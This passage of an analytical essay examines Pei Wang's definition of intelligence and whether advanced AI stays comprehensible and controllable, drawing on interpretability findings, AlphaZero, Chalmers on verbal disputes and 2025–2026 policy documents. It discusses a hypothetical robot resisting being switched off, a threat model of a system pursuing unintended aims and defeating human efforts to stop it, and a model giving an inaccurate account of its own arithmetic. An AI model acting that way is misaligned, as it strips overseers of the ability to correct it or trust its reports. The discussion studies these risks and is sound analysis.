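1. A live square with two or three live neighbours, out of eight, stays alive.
2. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
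3. Every other square is dead at the next step.

A two-by-two block of live squares never changes. Three live squares in a row switch between horizontal and vertical forever. But the R-pentomino, an arrangement of five live squares, keeps producing new shapes for 1,103 steps before it settles into simple patterns. People found that number by running the program, since nobody could guess it by looking at the rules.

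Running the program will always answer a question about the first thousand steps, or the first million. It may not answer the question of whether a pattern will *ever* turn into some other pattern, because we might wait forever. People have built Life patterns that work as general-purpose computers. A method that could answer this question for all patterns would therefore also tell us whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and we can prove that there is no such method:

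1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker. We give it any program and any input, and it always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. We use the checker to write a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop with its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
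3. Now we give Contrary its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If the checker reports that it will run forever, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. So we can know every rule of a system and still be unable to answer some questions about its future, and more intelligence wouldn't help. The same limit applies to machines used to predict other machines.

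The proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and we can still know a great deal about particular ones. For example, we can be certain that the two-by-two block will never change. Engineers can often write a program so that they can prove what they need to know about its behavior.

A real computer also has a finite memory, so without new input or random choices it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This makes the question answerable in principle but helps very little in practice, because a memory of just 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

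Wang's requirement of openness makes it harder to use the engineers' solution. Engineers know every signal a lift controller can receive, so they can prove that it never opens the doors between floors. An intelligent system in Wang's sense has to accept new tasks of any content, including ones nobody had thought of when the proof was written. Its designers could still prove some things about its fixed rules, such as that the confidence of a belief never reaches 1, but such proofs would be little help in predicting which beliefs the system will form.

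### Explanations that leave nothing out

Yampolskiy, who denies that humans are general intelligences, also doubts that we can fully understand advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), he claims that some of a system's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. His related claim, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human can completely understand an accurate explanation. An explanation has to leave something out to be simple enough for us, because a complete one may be about as complicated as the system itself.

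Suppose a bank's model uses 200 facts about each loan applicant and rejects one woman. If the bank tells her only that her income is too low, it leaves out the other 199 facts. A full explanation would have to include all 200 facts and how they interact, and there are 19,900 pairs alone. Neither she nor the bank's manager could keep all this in mind.

However, she may only want to know whether she would have got the loan if she earned £5,000 more. The bank can change that one number, run the model again and give her an exact answer. A short explanation can be entirely accurate if the question is narrow enough. But people may not know which questions to ask. If the model had rejected her because of the make of her phone, for example, perhaps nobody would think to check.

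People don't meet Yampolskiy's standard either. Nobody can give a complete and accurate account of what happened in her brain when she chose a house. We rely on partial accounts, which we usually understand because other people's minds are much like our own. Wang could therefore also argue that if a machine adapted by the same principles as people do, its mistakes might be of familiar kinds, and we could often guess at its reasons. He reports, for example, that NARS shows some of the same biases as human reasoning. But shared principles would help mainly where the machine's experience also resembles ours. People everywhere learn in much the same way, yet it can be hard to work out why someone from a very different culture took offence.

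The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach titled his 2020 commentary on Wang's definition *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes General Enough to Understand Itself*. In *What makes an intelligent system generally intelligent?*, Bach (2020) considers ascribing some intelligence to any system that can make models, then asks what would make such a system generally intelligent and whether humans qualify. He also points out that many functions are not learnable.

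This bears on Wang's argument if understanding something means having a usable model of it. Designers have a model of how their machine learns, but they need another for what it has learned, and they may be unable to acquire it. An extreme case is a table that lists every possible row of 40 zeros and ones, each with a yes or no chosen by coin toss. The table has about 1.1 trillion entries, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone can understand the rule, which is to look up the answer, but nobody could learn the table, because no entry gives any clue to the others.

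The table has no pattern for a machine to understand either. A machine that does well on new cases must have found some pattern in the old ones. That gives some reason to hope people can understand what it found, though the pattern could be too complicated for them.

### What researchers find inside a trained network

Neural networks provide the best evidence on whether knowing the principles means understanding the system, because their builders know the learning rule but generally not what it produces. A network contains numbers called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time to reduce the error in its predictions. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts w × 2 when the right answer is 10. If w is 3, it predicts 6. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, raises w to 3.8 and the prediction to 7.6. Large language models have billions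 of weights and are trained on the same basic idea, but we can't tell from it how a model will add numbers or write a poem.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such answers inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, circuit tracing, works roughly as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations, using parts called features that people can more easily interpret. One feature might be active when the text concerns Texas, for example.
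2. For a single prompt, they trace which features influenced which others, and how these led to the model's answer.
3. They test the resulting account by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its answer changes as they expect.

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, the model used two groups of features instead of carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. One group estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these gave 95.

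When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. A user who relied on the model's explanation would have been wrong about how it added, even though both the explanation and the answer looked good.

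Researchers can therefore sometimes discover why a model did something, even when nobody designed the method it used and its own account is mistaken. But they often can't. Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model was doing, and Anthropic said at the time that a short prompt could take a person a few hours to analyse. Tracing methods may have improved since March 2025. More importantly, explaining how a model computes one sum isn't enough to show what it has learned about arithmetic. Researchers would also have to find out when it uses this method and when it uses others.

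The experiments also let the researchers make some modest predictions. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. They understood a small part of the model well enough to predict the effect of changing it. Predicting what the same model will do over a week of unsupervised work is much harder.

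### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A network may also have learned something that no human knew. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and became much stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied whether people could learn from it.

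They began by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. From the difference between the network's internal activity in the two cases, they extracted a mathematical direction that represented a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that passed two tests:

- Novelty. The concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted games between strong human players.
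- Teachability. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at choosing the right moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept.

They then gave positions of this type to four top grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves without help. Next they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's choices. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

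This result is encouraging, because knowledge beyond ours might have turned out to be useless to us. AlphaZero's playing strength doesn't by itself show that people can't comprehend its ideas. The result also fits Deutsch's view that people can come to understand whatever a machine understands.

There were only four players, though, so we shouldn't make much of the size of the improvement, and some of it may have come from practice. The test for teachability also removed the concepts that were hardest to pass on. The study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and most people would have learned much less. They learned by studying examples, and although finding the right move more often is a form of understanding, it may not enable a player to say what the concept is or to predict what AlphaZero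 will do in other positions.

### Whether trained networks are a fair test

Wang has a good reply to the evidence from networks. His argument concerns people who have understood the principles of intelligence and put them into a computer. Someone can know a rule for reducing errors without meeting this condition, because the rule isn't a theory of intelligence. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* says that "machine learning" now usually means "function approximation using statistics", and denies that the mainstream techniques will naturally grow into AGI. If the builders of a network don't understand how it thinks, Wang can say this is because they skipped the step he considers essential, which is understanding the principles of intelligence.

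The reply is right about one important difference. The designers of NARS wrote its rules of inference and can say what each one does. In a language model, training produces both the model's knowledge and much of how it handles new information. If a user shows the model three words in a made-up code and it translates a fourth, it is using its recent experience by a method nobody programmed. Its builders may therefore lack even the knowledge of general rules that Wang's builders would have.

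But Wang's builders would still lack the other three kinds of understanding, because their machine learns from long experience by rules that don't mention any particular subject. The same is true of a network. If NARS ever learned as much as a language model, its designers would have to search its memory much as Anthropic's researchers search a network. Reading sentences instead of unlabelled numbers might help them a great deal, but NARS hasn't yet learned enough for anyone to find out.

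Being predictable in principle doesn't distinguish NARS from a network either. Anyone who has a network's weights and its input can calculate what it will do, apart from any random choices. For a network with 100 billion weights, this takes about 200 billion additions and multiplications per word. A person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years to calculate the first word. If being able to do this calculation counts as predictability in principle, then even networks that their builders don't fully understand are predictable in principle.

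Wang and his co-authors conclude, more cautiously, that AGI won't make computer systems "completely incomprehensible, unpredictable, and uncontrollable". The word "completely" makes this claim much easier to defend. Someone who knows how NARS weighs evidence can rule out some types of behaviour and learn more by inspecting its memory. A system that is partly comprehensible in this way can still do something important that nobody foresaw.

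The reply about networks also creates a problem for Wang's argument. Suppose a trained network came to handle new situations as well as people do. If Wang called it intelligent, he would have to admit that people can build an intelligent machine without understanding its principles, and his argument would lose a premise. If he denied that it was intelligent, he could keep the argument but could not use it to conclude anything about how well we could understand that network.

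Crosby and Shevlin want success at tasks to count for slightly more in Wang's definition, which would push him towards calling the system intelligent. Wang would more likely deny that it is, since he regards mainstream AI as pursuing a different objective from his own. That is consistent with his definition, but it means his assurance that intelligent machines will stay comprehensible covers only machines built from a theory like his. So far, the most capable machines have come from training instead.

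## Whether the choice of definition changes the danger

If a trained network cut off a city's electricity, it would do the same harm whether or not Wang called it intelligent. People who worry about powerful machines may therefore suspect that the dispute over definitions is only about a word. In his exchange with Wang, Muehlhauser tried to avoid a "merely verbal" dispute by telling him he could call the efficient pursuit of goals "instrumental rationality" instead of "intelligence" if he preferred.

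### A test for verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers, who also set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, offers a way to check whether a dispute arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He calls such disputes verbal. His first example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

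Chalmers's method of elimination has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two sides still disagree, and not just verbally. Settling this sentence should normally settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was wholly verbal.

The method can fail for words so basic that no other words can express what they mean. Chalmers considers whether "good" is one of them. "Intelligence" probably isn't, since we can talk about planning, learning and solving problems instead.

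For disputes about what something is, he suggests replacing the word with two new ones. Here, intelligence₁ could be the ability to solve problems, and intelligence₂ the principles that Wang describes. Wang doubts that a better form of intelligence₂ is possible, but Bostrom's superintelligence needs only more intelligence₁ than people have, which Wang accepts as possible, so the disagreement so far is verbal. But Muehlhauser and Wang also disagree about whether an advanced machine would keep its original goals, and they can state that disagreement without using either term.

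The dispute about danger is therefore partly verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later paper on Chalmers's topic, warns that calling a careful philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof. It is safer to apply the test to one premise at a time.

### An argument for catastrophe without the word

The table gives a common argument for catastrophic risk, first with the word "intelligence" and then without it.

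| Step | With the word | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers will build a superintelligence. | Developers will build a system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and research. |
| 2 | However intelligent it is, it may have the wrong aims. | It will pursue aims that its developers did not intend. |
| 3 | We won't be able to comprehend it. | Its developers won't notice and correct those aims in time. |
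| 4 | It will outwit us. | It will achieve its aims even though people try to stop it. |
| 5 | We will lose everything. | Achieving those aims will kill people or permanently deprive them of control. |

Step 1 means the same without the word "intelligence" because it is a claim about capability, which people can test. Wang expects machines to lack some abilities, but a machine that can't judge perfume could still plan better than we do.

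Surveys can also measure opinion about the danger without defining intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who responded, 38% estimated at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

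Step 2 is easier to judge without the word "intelligent". A reader of Muehlhauser and Wang's dialogue commented that we don't generally fear exceptionally intelligent people, since we expect them to be morally mature as well. This reply sounds plausible because "intelligent" can suggest wisdom. Skill at planning, persuasion and research doesn't suggest wisdom, and a successful fraudster may be very good at all three.

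Step 3 needs new support. The actor Stephen Fry signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. He said that superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power we could neither understand nor control. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him but defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't imply that nobody could understand or control the system. Evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere, for example from how little researchers can explain of what trained networks do.

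Step 4 probably loses the most force without the word "intelligent". "More intelligent" suggests an all-round superiority that makes victory seem certain. Without the word, we have to ask what resources the machine has. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell can't do much, but one with money, helpers and access to thousands of computers can. This also answers the comparison with gifted people, who have one body each, need sleep, and are usually only somewhat better than their colleagues. Another reader of the dialogue asked how dangerous an average person would be with power far beyond any human's, which is closer to the case in the argument.

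Step 5 depends on the machine's aims. Scher and colleagues describe two ways a machine could cause human extinction. It might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a powerful competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

Some version of every premise can therefore still be true, but steps 3 and 4 no longer seem true by definition. Someone can accept Wang's definition and still accept the whole argument, or reject it and still doubt step 4.

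### Yudkowsky's and Russell's versions

Two of the best-known people to argue that advanced AI is dangerous have stated the problem in ways that don't depend on the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky speaks of optimisation, by which he means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed to measure it in bits:

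optimisation = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a librarian wants eight different books in alphabetical order. There are 40,320 orders and only one is right, so if she succeeds, she has exerted log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits of optimisation. If she would be equally happy with any of ten orders, the figure is about 12 bits. The formula works for any preference, including one for reverse alphabetical order or for a world without libraries. This is why Yudkowsky thinks a machine could destroy us without hating us, because it had another use for our atoms.

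The number of bits depends on how we count outcomes, much as a score for problem solving depends on how we group the problems, so neither provides a universal scale. But the argument only requires that the machine can bring about outcomes that would almost never happen by chance and that people can't prevent.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. The danger he describes can be stated without the word "intelligent". A machine that is very good at achieving its objectives will produce very bad results if we have specified them badly. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Even a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

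Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets her decide, and she stops it whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving her in charge of the switch. A robot that was certain of its plan would gain nothing from asking her. The calculation assumes that she can recognise a bad plan, which may be difficult if the robot plans much better than she does.

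Wang counts Russell among those who define intelligence by a principle, so defining it that way doesn't by itself make someone less worried about superintelligence. Wang and Russell disagree more about whether a capable machine would have stable objectives. Wang expects objectives to change with experience, which weakens the prediction that a machine will pursue one goal relentlessly. But changing objectives aren't necessarily reassuring, because a machine can drift away from good aims as easily as from bad ones.

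### What people build and test

Definitions can still affect the danger by influencing which machines get built. Wang argues that a working definition usually determines the potential and limits of a research approach. Suppose two laboratories have the same budget. One defines intelligence by capability, so it keeps any method that raises its scores, whether or not anyone understands why it works. The other wants to implement principles of adaptation and rejects methods that it can't explain by those principles, even if its system performs poorly for years. The first laboratory will probably build a machine that is more capable but harder to understand than the second's.

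The laboratories will also test for different things, so each could miss a danger that the other would find. The first will check what its system can do on the day of release, while the second has more reason to check how its system changes over a year of use.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that conceptions of intelligence also influence how researchers interpret evidence. Those they call realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a type of agent and its surroundings, and that nobody can usefully rank them on one scale. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly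 in a forest, so pluralists doubt that there is one best way to navigate.

The two groups read the same results differently:

- Performance improves smoothly across many tasks as developers make language models bigger. Realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they chose. Pluralists like to quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
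- A model fails at long-term planning. For realists, this is a missing component that more training or better engineering can supply. Pluralists take it as a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind.
- A model suddenly becomes able to do arithmetic. Realists may see a new ability emerging, and pluralists an effect of how researchers score the test.

The way a task is scored can produce a sudden jump in results. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right. As that chance rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from about 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A researcher who counts correct digits sees steady improvement, while one who counts correct answers sees an ability appear, and both are right about the numbers. If we avoid the word "intelligence" here,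 we can ask what the next model will do on a task nobody has tried, which an experiment can settle.

Oldenburg and colleagues trace disagreements about risk to the same source. They expect realists to worry mainly about superintelligence and to favour regulating general capability. They expect pluralists to worry about particular uses, such as biased software in criminal justice, and to want separate rules for each. They give the EU's AI Act as an example of the second approach, because it classifies risks by how people use a system. But the Act also takes the first approach, with rules for general-purpose models and a presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

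The paper supports its claims with contrasting publications, not a survey, so it doesn't show how often a conception of intelligence determines how someone interprets the evidence. The evidence may also shape the conception, since a researcher might become a realist after seeing one model improve at many tasks. Wang doesn't fit neatly either, because he looks for one set of principles behind all intelligence, as a realist would, but doesn't consider superintelligence the main risk.

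### Educating the machine

Wang told Muehlhauser in 2012 that AGI safety is an important issue, but disagreed that researchers should work out how to make AGI safe before working out how to build it. In his view, a machine's intelligence comes mainly from its design and is morally neutral, while its experience strongly influences its goals. A friendly machine would therefore be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compared designers to parents, who can't choose to have only babies who will never become criminals. He expected researchers to learn how to educate machines by working with "baby AGIs".

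He didn't think education could guarantee safety either. People seldom agree on goals, so it is unclear whose goals the machine should learn. Even a machine with goals that everyone accepted could do harm through ignorance. For example, a machine whose goal is to help a patient might give her a drug she is allergic to because it has no information about the allergy.

Muehlhauser had several objections:

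- Education and design may not be alternatives. The most promising approach he knew of was to design a machine that learns human values and works out what people would want if they knew more.
- Some safety research can begin before anyone knows how to build AGI. Finding out what people actually want is one example.
- More research doesn't always bring more safety. He asked whether scientists should vigorously try to make the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier because they would learn something from it.

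Wang is probably right that a good theory of education requires knowing how the pupil learns. But the comparison with bird flu shows that we can need knowledge and still have good reason to be careful about how we get it. Wang replied that nobody then had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down their research. A reader drew the opposite conclusion from Wang's comparison with parents, arguing that children often grow up to behave badly, so if AGI is like a child, this is a reason not to build it.

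Teachers of machines would have an advantage over parents because they could save a copy of the learner, try a lesson and go back to the copy if the lesson went wrong. But copying also spreads mistakes. A machine that passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. If its owner then runs many copies that together handle a million tasks a day, there could be 3,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the tasks resemble the tests, which nobody can take for granted when a system accepts tasks of any content.

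If Wang is right about education, systems shaped by experience will need different regulation from systems fixed by their designers. An inspector can test a payroll program once and approve every identical copy. For a system that keeps learning, the approval would cover only its state on the day of the test, and two copies could behave differently a month later. A regulator would have to examine what the system had experienced, retest it periodically, and decide who is responsible for its education after the sale. This distinction would remain even if we stopped using the word "intelligence", because it depends only on whether the system keeps changing.

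### Definitions in public documents

Public documents about superintelligence mostly define it by capability or don't define it at all. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for the control of dangerous technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 and soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but an accompanying paragraph describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks".

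That is stricter than Hardin's definition in the institute's press release, which requires only "most" tasks. A machine that outperformed everyone at 70% of tasks would be a superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the Statement's. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased the term as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning a range of tasks. All three definitions are based on capability, and none specifies who chooses the tasks. None includes the developers' understanding of the machine, but that understanding could matter for the condition that scientists agree the machine is controllable.

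A prohibition on development also needs a test that works before the machine exists. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the institute that Muehlhauser once ran, have drafted an international agreement to fill this gap. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but their main rules are about computing:

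- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Inspectors could apply these limits without agreeing on what intelligence is, but the limits suit systems that need a lot of computing to train. A program like NARS might learn for years on an ordinary computer without reaching any of them. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, at first in machine learning and perhaps later in other approaches. To decide whether to restrict research on NARS, officials would need some view of what makes a system likely to become superintelligent, so the definition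 of intelligence would matter again.

The US government has adopted the term "super intelligence" without defining it. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's official language, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes Trump's explanation that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

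Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order can't change the legal definition of AI, which Congress set in a 2020 act. The act covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. This is closest to a definition by function in Wang's scheme, and it covers an ordinary spam filter. Officials will therefore call the filter "super intelligence" in their reports, though it is still legally AI. The act also fits badly with the machines in the argument for catastrophe, because they pursue aims nobody gave them rather than human-defined objectives. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition of super intelligence, and only Congress could make it law.

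On the same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have internal teams, outside auditors and board committees check the controls. IANS, Hindustan Times and Business Standard describe the accord but quote no definition of super intelligence from it. The companies can carry out many of these checks without one. For example, an auditor can test whether a model breaks into other computers without deciding how intelligent it is. But without a threshold for super intelligence, it is unclear which models need the full set of controls. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies can in practice decide this themselves.

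According to IANS, the accord leaves open the possibility that its safeguards will later become law. Chalmers notes that words matter in contracts and laws even when a dispute is verbal. A law based on the accord would have to specify which systems it covers, since one that covered all AI would restrict far more than one that covered only machines above human level.

### The condition on Wang's reassurance

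*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Scher and colleagues quote the prediction's other condition, that the builders have "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Wang's claim that intelligent machines will remain comprehensible depends on nearly the opposite condition, that their builders understand the principles of intelligence. The two claims are therefore mostly about different machines, and someone could consistently believe both.

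Wang promises only that people will understand the principles of a machine that meets his condition, and even then he doesn't promise that it will be safe. He told Muehlhauser that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that has to act with insufficient knowledge and resources. A regulator who wanted to rely on his reassurance would first have to ask the developers what theory of intelligence they had built into their system, and the developers of a trained network could only describe how they trained it.
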